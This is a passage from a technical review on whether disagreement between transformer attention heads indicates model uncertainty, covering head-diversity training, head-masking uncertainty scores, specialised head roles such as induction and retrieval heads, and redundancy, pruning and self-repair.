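The analogy is more useful for guiding training. An ensemble works best when its members are accurate and make different mistakes, and researchers have asked whether more varied heads likewise improve a transformer.

Li and colleagues, whose early disagreement scores depend so strongly on sentence length, built those scores into the training of translation models. The training objective became

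$$J = L + \lambda D$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood of the correct translation, $D$ rewards disagreement and $\lambda$ was 1. They tried three versions of $D$, which separate the heads' value vectors, the positions they attend to, or their outputs. On Chinese-to-English translation, the ordinary model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 24.13. Separating the value vectors raised it to 24.64, separating the positions to 24.42, and separating the outputs to 24.78. Combining penalties brought no further gain. With output disagreement throughout the model, the score reached 24.85, and English-to-German translation improved from 27.64 to 28.51.

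The measured output disagreement rose from 0.881, about the level of perpendicular outputs, to 0.997. The score includes pairs of a head with itself. Without them, 0.997 implies an average cosine of about −0.14 between different heads, close to −1/7, the lowest average that eight vectors can have. Training had therefore made the outputs point away from each other, although Li and colleagues interpret the higher score as almost perpendicular. Disagreement over attended positions stayed practically the same, at 0.006 against 0.007. A training penalty can thus push output disagreement almost to its maximum while translations improve. High disagreement in such a model is weak evidence of uncertainty about a particular sentence, and the experiment did not measure uncertainty.

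An, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Repulsive Attention*, take the analogy literally. They treat the parameters of each head, $\theta_i$, as one sample from a posterior distribution over attention parameters, and replace the usual gradient update with a method for drawing varied samples:

$$\phi(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[-\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}U(\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j}\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big]$$

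Here $M$ is the number of heads, and $U$ is the training loss if the prior over parameters is uniform. The function $\kappa$ is large when two heads have similar parameters. The term with $U$ moves each head towards better predictions, using the gradients of similar heads as well as its own. The other term pushes similar heads apart. The architecture stays the same.

The method improved several kinds of model. In a 30-head classifier that predicts star ratings from Yelp reviews, it raised accuracy from 69.3% to as much as 71.7%, and the average distance between the heads' outputs grew from 0.246 to 1.655. In one four-star review, almost all the heads of an ordinary version focused on the word "amazing", while the repulsive version also attended to the reviewer's complaints. English-to-German translation improved from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU. But greater distance did not always mean greater accuracy.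 On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the variant with a distance of 1.370 was slightly more accurate than the one with 1.688.

An and colleagues also examined uncertainty, which makes their study the best evidence for the analogy. On the sentence-pair test, the repulsive model was better calibrated and less overconfident. They then gave the Yelp classifier tweets from a dataset about their writers' ages. None of its star ratings could be correct for these tweets, so the repulsive model was right to make predictions with higher entropy.

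Both tests compare one model's final predictions with another's. They suggest that training heads to differ can improve a model's confidence estimates overall, but neither measures whether a given model is less certain on the inputs where its heads differ most.

The Bayesian interpretation is also incomplete, because a posterior over one head's parameters needs a measure of how well that head explains the data, and the algorithm computes the loss from all heads together. Samples from a posterior should be interchangeable, but repulsive training made the translation model's heads less interchangeable. When An and colleagues removed heads one at a time, most removals hardly affected the ordinary model, but the repulsive model depended on more of its heads. Its heads were less like ensemble members, any of which can be left out, because each had become more useful as part of one predictor.

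### Making whole predictors by masking heads

Another approach can build an ensemble from a single trained model by temporarily switching off a few heads at a time. Each variant is a slightly different model that still produces a full distribution over the next token. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* to find predictions that look confident but depend on a few heads.

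Their procedure starts with an ordinary answer, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step. This text then stays fixed. They choose one layer about 60% of the way through the model and draw 40 random masks, each of which switches off every head in that layer with a probability of 0.15. With 32 heads, a mask removes 4.8 on average. Masking sets a head's output to zero before the output matrix and leaves its attention weights as they were. The layers below need to run only once, and the layers from the masked one upwards run again under each mask. For every token of the answer, this gives 40 distributions $p^{(s)}$, and the score is their mutual information:

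$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40} H\big(p^{(s)}\big)$$

To save computation, the procedure keeps the 64 most probable tokens from each run and groups the rest together. It uses 40 masks so that every head is likely to be tested. Each mask removes a given head with probability 0.15, so the chance that none of the 40 removes it is $0.85^{40}$, or 0.0015, and the chance of missing at least one of the 32 heads is below 5%. Removing too many heads at once would break the model, and the rate of 0.15 keeps the number removed at or below eight in about 95% of masks.

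Different masks may favour "sleep" and "sleeping", which mean nearly the same thing. To discount such differences, the main version of the score multiplies the mutual information by $1 - A$, where $A$ is the average similarity between the tokens that two masked runs favour, and then averages over the answer. A third version adjusts this correction according to how much ten sampled answers differ.

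These masked models are much closer to an ensemble than the heads are, because each one predicts the answer, the score averages their probabilities, and the same random rule generates all the masks. But the researchers chose that rule, and it does not reflect which models the training data support. Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind Monte Carlo dropout does not directly apply to language models trained without dropout. They also cite formal objections to the entropy decomposition, and they treat the score as a measure of disagreement without claiming that it isolates epistemic uncertainty.

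### What masking reveals about confident errors

Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all without instruction tuning. Three of the datasets include text containing the answer: CoQA has questions about stories, SQuAD has questions about informational passages, and BabiQA has short synthetic stories about where people are. As a control, the models answered TriviaQA questions from memory. Kim and colleagues judged whether each answer was right using an automatic measure of its agreement with the reference answer.

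The 17 baselines included the probability of the answer, predictive entropy, semantic entropy (which groups ten sampled answers by meaning) and RAUQ, which uses attention weights without altering the model. The main metric is 1 when rejecting answers by their score removes the worst ones first, and 0 when it does no better than rejecting at random. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, the best masking score reached 0.53, against 0.47 for the best baseline. On TriviaQA, the best masking score reached 0.66, below the best baseline's 0.72.

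On datasets that supply a text, the best masking score beat the best baseline in eight of the twelve model-dataset combinations, but only three of those differences were statistically significant. It was significantly worse in the other four. On TriviaQA, it was significantly worse for three of the four models.

The clearest gain is on confident errors. The researchers took the most probable half of Qwen3-4B's answers, then discarded the half of those with either the highest masking scores or the highest predictive entropy.

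| Dataset | Errors among confident answers | After discarding by masking score | After discarding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (from memory) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

In some of the confident BabiQA errors, most masked runs repeated the wrong answer, such as "bedroom", while a minority gave the right one, "garden". The ordinary prediction and its entropy did not reveal this alternative.

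The advantage over entropy is limited, and Qwen3-4B showed none on SQuAD. On CoQA, the token-level mutual information and predictive entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.9, so the two measures mostly overlap. After the researchers removed the part of the masking score explained by answer probability and entropy, the remainder still predicted errors in five of six tests with a supplied text, but only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.60. One of those five, SQuAD with Qwen3-4B, fell to 0.501 when they drew a new set of masks. On TriviaQA, the remainder predicted errors no better than chance. Adding the masking score to probability and entropy also did not improve a selector trained on all answers.

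Kim and colleagues also tested whether mutual information identifies predictions that depend on particular heads. For each dataset, they took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information in Qwen3-4B and switched off the heads that mattered most to each token. Removing one head changed the predicted token in 14% to 25% of cases, and removing eight changed it in 25% to 63%. Among the 200 tokens with the lowest mutual information, at most 1% changed. The score therefore identifies dependence on particular heads, but that does not make it good at finding errors. When they removed two or more heads, predictions changed most often on TriviaQA, where the score was worse than simple baselines at finding errors.

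On BabiQA, by contrast, masking heads hardly affected Llama-2-7B, even when its answers were wrong. The average mutual information was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, and the masking scores were much worse than answer probability at ranking errors.

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast by where the information comes from. Attention heads carry facts from a supplied text to the answer, whereas feed-forward networks store much of what a model recalls from memory. Removing the passages from the SQuAD questions supports this explanation, because the masking score went from being statistically tied with answer probability to being significantly worse. They write that their hypothesis would fail if disturbing other components of the same layer in a similar way reproduced the signal. They report no such comparison, so it remains open how much of the signal is specific to attention heads.

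### Selected heads and uncertainty in prompts

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* also intervenes on heads, but in an attempt to separately measure the uncertainty that comes from the data. In-context learning is when a model infers a task from worked examples in its prompt, and the data is uncertain in this sense if those examples have contradictory labels.

In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model infers a hidden concept $\phi$ from the examples and predicts the answer given that concept. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy that remains once $\phi$ is known, averaged over plausible concepts. To approximate a concept, the researchers select the 20 heads that do most to restore the correct answer when the prompt's labels are shuffled. They sum these heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt and add the result to the residual stream a third of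 the way through the model. The entropy of the resulting prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. They subtract it from the ordinary predictive entropy to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The theory calls for an average over many concepts, but in practice the method uses one injection, so it has no ensemble. It adds the heads' outputs and does not measure disagreement between them. The subtraction is also not a true mutual information, because it can be negative. In an ensemble, the total entropy is the entropy of the members' average prediction, so the difference cannot fall below zero, but here the ordinary prediction is not an average of the modified ones.

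The researchers compared the single injection with averages over up to 50 random selections from the chosen heads, using Llama-2-7B. The estimates differed by an average of 0.042 with one random selection and 0.024 with 50, while the typical estimate was 1.302. The choice among these heads made little difference, which justifies the shortcut in practice but doesn't show that the injections represent draws from a posterior. The researchers call that interpretation "indirect".

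Its main test gradually raises the share of wrong labels in the prompt and checks whether the estimate rises too. For Llama-2-70B on multiple-choice vocabulary questions, the rank correlation was 0.798, against 0.734 for ordinary predictive entropy. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.167, slightly below the 0.177 for entropy. A good aleatoric estimate also should not change with rewordings and stray symbols in the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate's correlation with such changes was 0.289, almost the same as the 0.295 for entropy. The intervention sometimes tracks noisy labels better than entropy does, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

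### Change under masking and spread in one run

An ordinary run produces one prediction, and the spread between heads is variation among the components that produced it. Masking heads produces several predictions, so we can measure how much they differ. The example below removes each of the four heads in turn from the simplified model with two candidate tokens, then computes the mutual information of the four resulting predictions.

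| Contributions to the gap | Variance across heads | Probability with all heads | Probabilities with one head removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.953 each time | 0 |
| 5, −3, 4, −2 | 12.5 | 0.982 | 0.269, 0.999, 0.500, 0.998 | 0.293 |
| 12, −3, 12, −2 | 52.7 | above 0.999 | 0.999 or higher each time | below 0.001 |

The first two rows have the same confidence, and only masking reveals that the second prediction depends on individual heads. The third row has by far the largest variance, but its total is so high that removing any one head makes little difference. Mutual information under masking depends on how large the contributions are relative to the total, which variance across heads does not measure.

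A real model is more complicated, because later layers respond to the missing output and other heads may compensate for it. But the two measurements are still distinct. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, each head in the masked layer has the same attention pattern in all 40 runs, so the divergence between the heads' patterns also stays the same, however much the predictions change.

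## How much of the spread comes from heads doing different jobs?

Researchers who inspect individual attention heads often find that a head has a usual role, such as attending to the previous token or copying a repeated word. To treat disagreement between heads as a sign of doubt, researchers must first separate the persistent differences between roles from the differences specific to the input.

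### Heads that follow position

The simplest role for a head is to attend to the previous token. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found such a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Its attention pattern seems to depend only on token position.

They also worked out how a model can build one. Gemma, like many language models, encodes position by splitting queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotating each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. Suppose every token has the same key in that pair, and the query is the same vector turned by one step. A token $r$ places back then gets a score of

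$$s(r) = c\,\cos(r-1)$$

where $c$ grows with the lengths of the query and key. The previous token ($r=1$) scores $c$, while the current token and the one two places back score only $0.54c$. No other distance reaches $c$, so for a text of a given length, a large enough $c$ brings the weight on the previous token as close to 1 as one likes. The meaning of the tokens does not enter the formula. Such a head has the same pattern on a nursery rhyme and on an obscure legal clause of the same length, and its divergence from heads that respond to content carries little information about either text.

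### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head attends to B and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by these two behaviours on random repeated tokens. The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head can then find B by searching for a position that came after an A.

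A common test repeats a random sequence and measures how much attention goes to the right place. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses $N = 1{,}000$ tokens and a score that can be written as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

Each term is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on that following token.

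Ablation shows that models need these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most of what models learn from a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds through ablations that accuracy on tasks taught by a few worked examples instead depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division in three models, and reports that removing induction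 heads does more damage as the text gets longer.

Some of the difference between roles is visible in the weights, before the model reads any text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculates how strongly each head's attention scores can vary with distance, relative to the part that doesn't depend on distance. In four models, heads with low values tended to have high induction scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The measure describes what a head can do, and a head that can use position may not do so on a particular input. But one difficult sentence cannot cause a difference that is already in the weights.

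### Retrieval heads and name movers

Retrieval heads copy facts from long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying when the token it attended to most was inside the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was producing. In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads copied more than a tenth of the sentence on average. Masking the 50 heads that copied the most prevented most of the retrieval in every model, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

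When a model answers such a question correctly, a few heads attend to the hidden sentence while most attend elsewhere. Wu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, in which the model invents an answer, from incomplete answers and answers taken from the wrong passage. During hallucinations, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, where many other heads attend anyway. Between-head divergence may therefore have been lower on hallucinations than on correct answers, although the retrieval score does not measure divergence.

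The heads that do the copying also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied a similar test at every step. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 were copying at an average step, but 238 did so at least once. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring steps, only 28% were active at both. Masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking a similar number of the heads with the best average scores. This comparison somewhat favours the step-by-step selection, which picks heads that already attend to the token the model is about to produce. Even so, a model can copy a whole sentence correctly while the heads that stand out from the rest keep changing.

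Heads may also attend to different words because they handle different steps of one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 Small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". From the last token, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Four other heads attend from the same position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pass on information that steers the name movers away from "John".

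To test these roles, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activations along selected paths with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit gap between the two names shrank when they did this on the direct path from a name mover to the output. Doing it on the paths from the four other heads to the name movers increased the weight the name movers gave to "John".

GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, partly because two groups of its heads attend to different names. The correct name's average probability was still only 49%, presumably because words such as "the" could also come next.

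### Idle heads and the first token

Many heads have nothing useful to do at most positions. The softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head must still attend to something. It can attend to a token that contributes almost nothing, which is one function of an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. That marker has a very short value vector, so the head's output is close to zero.

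*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a model needs an attention sink to solve a task in which it must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. To solve this task with error approaching zero, a single layer of softmax attention must put nearly all its weight on a fixed token wherever the trigger is absent. The paper also shows a head in a real model that attends to varied tokens in computer code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text.

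Idle heads have similar attention patterns, and the divergence between heads rises when something in the text activates one of them. If ten heads put all their weight on the first token, the between-head divergence is zero. If an apostrophe then makes one head move all its weight to another token, the divergence rises to 0.325, regardless of how predictable the next word is.

Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. A larger model could therefore show less disagreement than a smaller one because a larger share of its heads is idle at any moment.

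Attention to a sink does not prove that a head is idle, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates sinks with near-zero values from sinks that hold information and broadcast it to other positions. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested for idle heads more directly by removing them in 14 models, choosing the heads separately for each input. On average, they could set more than 12% of heads to zero and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was usually the best guide to which heads were idle. A rule based on attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

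Some newer designs further weaken the link between where a head attends and how much it outputs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets a head output nothing regardless of where it attends, which removes the reason for a sink. In a model with such gates, the attention patterns of idle heads could differ widely without affecting the prediction.

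### High divergence with a near-certain prediction

Now take a sentence from Olsson and colleagues, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head would continue with "sat". Compare it with "Our neighbour bought a cat", which could continue in many ways. Suppose that one layer has four heads with the roles below. (A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token.)

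| Head | Main target at the final "cat", repeated text | Main target at "cat", new text |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | second "The" | "a" |
| Duplicate-token | first "cat" | first token |
| Induction | "sat" | first token |
| Idle | first token | first token |

In this example, each head puts 0.91 of its weight on its main target and 0.03 on each of three other tokens. In the repeated text, those three are the other heads' targets. The average pattern is then 0.25 on each of the four tokens, and the between-head divergence is 0.985, out of a maximum of 1.386 for four heads. In the new text, the duplicate-token and induction heads have no match, so their main target is the first token, the same as the idle head's. If the heads again spread their remaining weight over a shared set of four tokens, the divergence falls to 0.412.

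Suppose there are only two candidate continuations in each case. In the repeated text, the induction head adds 6 to the logit gap in favour of "sat", and nothing else affects the gap. The probability of "sat" is then 0.998, and the predictive entropy is 0.017. In the new text, no head contributes to the gap, so each candidate has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693. The heads disagree more than twice as much on the repeated text, even though the predictive entropy is much lower there.

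These numbers are invented, and a real model has many more heads, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. A familiar pattern can activate specialised heads that would otherwise be idle, which raises disagreement while making the next word easier to predict.

### What a label leaves out

Most of the evidence for these roles comes from narrow tests, and a head may behave differently on other text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into features that people can interpret, and inspected the ten features to which each head contributed most. The ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. To check one case without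 the autoencoder, they ablated each head in a late layer, one at a time. The same head mattered most for both copying digits and completing web addresses.

Two heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in one layer. When a single token recurs, one has an induction score of about 0.7 and the other scores less than 0.3. The second head's score rises above 0.7 only when at least two tokens in a row match. The two heads can therefore diverge just because the repeated phrase is short.

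Anthropic's HeadVis tool makes it easier to compare a head's label with its behaviour on ordinary text. It displays a head's attention across a broad dataset and estimates which features at each position produced that attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes four case studies of Claude Haiku 3.5 using the tool, and concludes that a head's behaviour on broad data "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

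One induction head matched more than exact repeats. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because both words have an "ee" sound at the end of a line. It then promoted another line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A score that counts only exact repeats would miss this match.

Earlier work had found that another head tracks the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On broad data, it also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up years such as 1776. A statistical projection of the head's queries, keys and outputs separated the three behaviours into clusters. This description of the head was still incomplete, because it attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that its attention on sample texts had not revealed.

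The third head had been labeled "answer selection" based on multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad data were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, including the label in a sentiment task and the next speaker in a dialogue. The projection showed no separate clusters. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

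The last head attends to things that don't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when only four did. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. The attention weight was 0.87, and it dropped to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia".

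Someone who saw only the tokens might mistake the attention to "a" for noise or confusion, although it followed from the head's usual behaviour. Researchers can now check heads' usual behaviour in many open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Usual level and deviation

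The spread on one input combines standing differences between heads with changes specific to that input. To separate them, choose one number for each head, such as its weight on the previous token, and write its value on input $x$ as a usual level plus a deviation:

$$a^h(x) = \mu^h + \delta^h(x)$$

The usual level $\mu^h$ is the head's average over many inputs. The variance across heads then has three terms:

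$$\mathrm{Var}_h[a^h(x)] = \mathrm{Var}_h[\mu^h] + \mathrm{Var}_h[\delta^h(x)] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_h[\mu^h, \delta^h(x)]$$

The first term is the spread produced by the heads' different roles, and it is the same for every input. The second measures how unevenly the heads deviate from their usual levels. The covariance is negative when heads with high usual levels drop or heads with low ones rise, which makes the heads more alike.

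Suppose four heads usually put 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of their attention weight on the previous token. The table shows what happens to the variance across heads when they depart from those levels.

| Weights on this input | Spread from roles | Variance of deviations | Twice the covariance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (usual) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0675 | −0.18 | 0.0075 |
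| 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0675 | −0.06 | 0.1275 |
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The total variance is not enough to tell whether the heads are behaving normally. In the second row, the previous-token head no longer does its usual job, but the variance falls by 94%. In the third, a different head changes by the same amount and the variance hardly moves. In the last row, every head changes by an equal amount and the variance does not change.

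More generally, if only head $k$ deviates, by an amount $d$, the variance changes by

$$\frac{d^2}{H}\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big) + \frac{2d\,(\mu^k-\bar\mu)}{H}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average usual level. In this example, any drop in the first head's weight lowers the variance, even a drop to zero. A detector that looked for high disagreement would miss the failure of the one head that specialises in the previous token. The case has some practical interest, since one study discussed below reports a drop in attention to the previous token when models make errors.

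Averaging over inputs gives one way to answer the question of how much spread comes from roles. Each head's deviations average to zero by definition, so the covariance term does too:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_h[a^h(x)]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_h[\mu^h] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_h[\delta^h(x)]\big]$$

The share of the spread that comes from heads doing different jobs is the first term on the right divided by the total. This share varies with the model, the measure and the texts. Even when it is high, the deviations could still carry a useful signal.

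Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured part of this split while training a model with 144 heads. For each head, they calculated how much its attention patterns varied around their average over a set of texts. In each of three training runs, 30 or 31 of the 36 steadiest heads a quarter of the way through training were still among the steadiest at the halfway point. These heads were mostly in early layers and tended to spread their attention widely. Their patterns would contribute to disagreement in much the same way on most inputs. However, low variation does not directly measure a head's role, because it also depends on how concentrated the head's attention is.

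It is harder to choose a usual level for a head with several functions. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous token when it is joining the pieces of a word and 0.1 otherwise, and the two situations are equally common. Its average is 0.5, so it appears to deviate by 0.4 on every token, even though both weights are normal for it. Comparing the head with its own behaviour on similar tokens would avoid this error, but that requires knowing which similarities affect the head's behaviour.

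## What does redundancy among heads do to their agreement?

Heads are redundant when their work overlaps, so that removing one changes little or others make up for it. When many heads raise the logit of the same token, some may be redundant, and their agreement then adds little support for the prediction, much as witnesses who all read the same newspaper add little to one another's accounts.

### The effective number of heads

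Suppose that each of $H$ heads gives a noisy reading of how strongly the text favours one candidate over another. Each reading has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two heads have the same correlation $r$. The error of the average reading then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{H}\,\big[1 + (H-1)\,r\big]$$

With $n$ independent heads, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent heads:

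$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{H}{1 + (H-1)\,r}$$

For 32 heads with $r = 0.5$, the effective number of independent heads is 32/16.5, or about 1.9. Doubling the number of heads to 64 raises it only to 1.97, and it can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2, however many heads there are. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 32 heads equivalent to about 7.8 independent ones.

The $r$ in the formula is the correlation between the heads' errors. Accurate heads often agree because they are right, so a high correlation between their contributions does not prove redundancy. Estimating $r$ requires many inputs with known answers, so one attention map is not enough. The formula also assumes that every pair of heads is equally correlated, though some heads overlap much more than others.

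Heads in the same layer are still likely to share errors, because they all read the same residual stream. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, the three name-mover heads that copy "Mary" depend on the same earlier heads to steer them away from the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues exploited this dependence by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues did not fully trace what happens on the altered texts, but agreement among heads that rely on the same signal should not count as independent evidence.

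The number of agreeing heads also depends on how a model's computation is divided among them. If three heads contribute 3, −1 and −1 to the logit gap in favour of "France", two of the three lower the gap. If the first head is then replaced with three copies of itself, each with its output matrix divided by three, the contributions become 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and three of the five heads raise the gap. The variance across heads also drops from 3.56 to 0.96, even though both models compute the same function and give "France" a probability of 0.731 if nothing else affects the gap.

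### What pruning found

Early evidence of redundancy came from pruning, the permanent removal of heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, switching off a single head changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads, and for four of those eight the score rose. Most layers still worked with only one head. The clearest exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head reduced the model's BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points.

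Michel and colleagues then removed multiple heads at once from across the whole model, starting with those the loss was least sensitive to. They could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and further pruning caused a sharp fall. When they pruned only the encoder's self-attention and left a fifth of its heads, the model scored about 30. That was about six points lower than with all of them, even though almost every encoder head had seemed dispensable on its own.

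Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further by letting the model adapt to losing heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. In an English-to-Russian model, closing the gates of 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The last heads to close were those with clear roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object.

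The other 38 heads may still have contributed before they were pruned. As the number of heads shrank, some of the remaining ones took on additional functions. For example, heads that had tracked position began to track grammar too. The extra heads may also have helped during training, because when Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the reduced numbers of heads, those models mostly scored a little lower than the pruned ones.

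Surplus heads can also disagree with one another. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), roughly one head per hidden feature is enough, and pruning the rest does little harm. The surplus heads still attend to tokens, often irrelevant ones. As with idle heads, this can raise or lower the divergence between heads without reflecting any uncertainty about the answer.

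### Heads with fixed attention patterns

A gentler alternative to pruning is to keep a head but fix its attention pattern so that it no longer depends on the text. Li and colleagues, whose study of 144 heads came up earlier, did this halfway through training. They picked the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts and replaced each head's attention weights with their average across texts. The heads still gathered value vectors from the current text, but always in the same proportions at a given position.

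Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing 50% raised it by 2.49%. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. Picking the heads at random nearly doubled the increase at 25%. When Li and colleagues fixed 25% of the heads only at the end of training, perplexity rose by 8.2%, presumably because the rest of the model had no chance to adapt.

A head with a steady attention pattern can still be useful. In a comparison with equal amounts of training data, fixing the attention patterns of half the heads raised perplexity by 2.50%, while removing those heads raised it by 3.03%. Li and colleagues also trained several models to recall values paired with keys, using eight pairs per text, and tested them on texts with 64 pairs. The model with fixed patterns recalled 54.4% of the values, compared with 26% to 29% for the ordinary and pruned models.

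When two heads have fixed attention patterns, the patterns agree to the same degree on every text, so their agreement is not evidence about any particular input. The heads' outputs can still vary, because the value vectors vary with the text.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Some redundancy becomes visible only after an ablation. Wang and colleagues found this while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences containing unrelated names, and the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest backup name movers.

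In the unaltered model, four of these eight heads resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two tended to copy "John". In a vote count on that model, the last two would have counted toward the wrong name, although they were among the heads that contributed most to "Mary" once the name movers were removed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused this self-repair, since training with random units switched off should make a network robust to losing them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle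 of the network, the other layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less.

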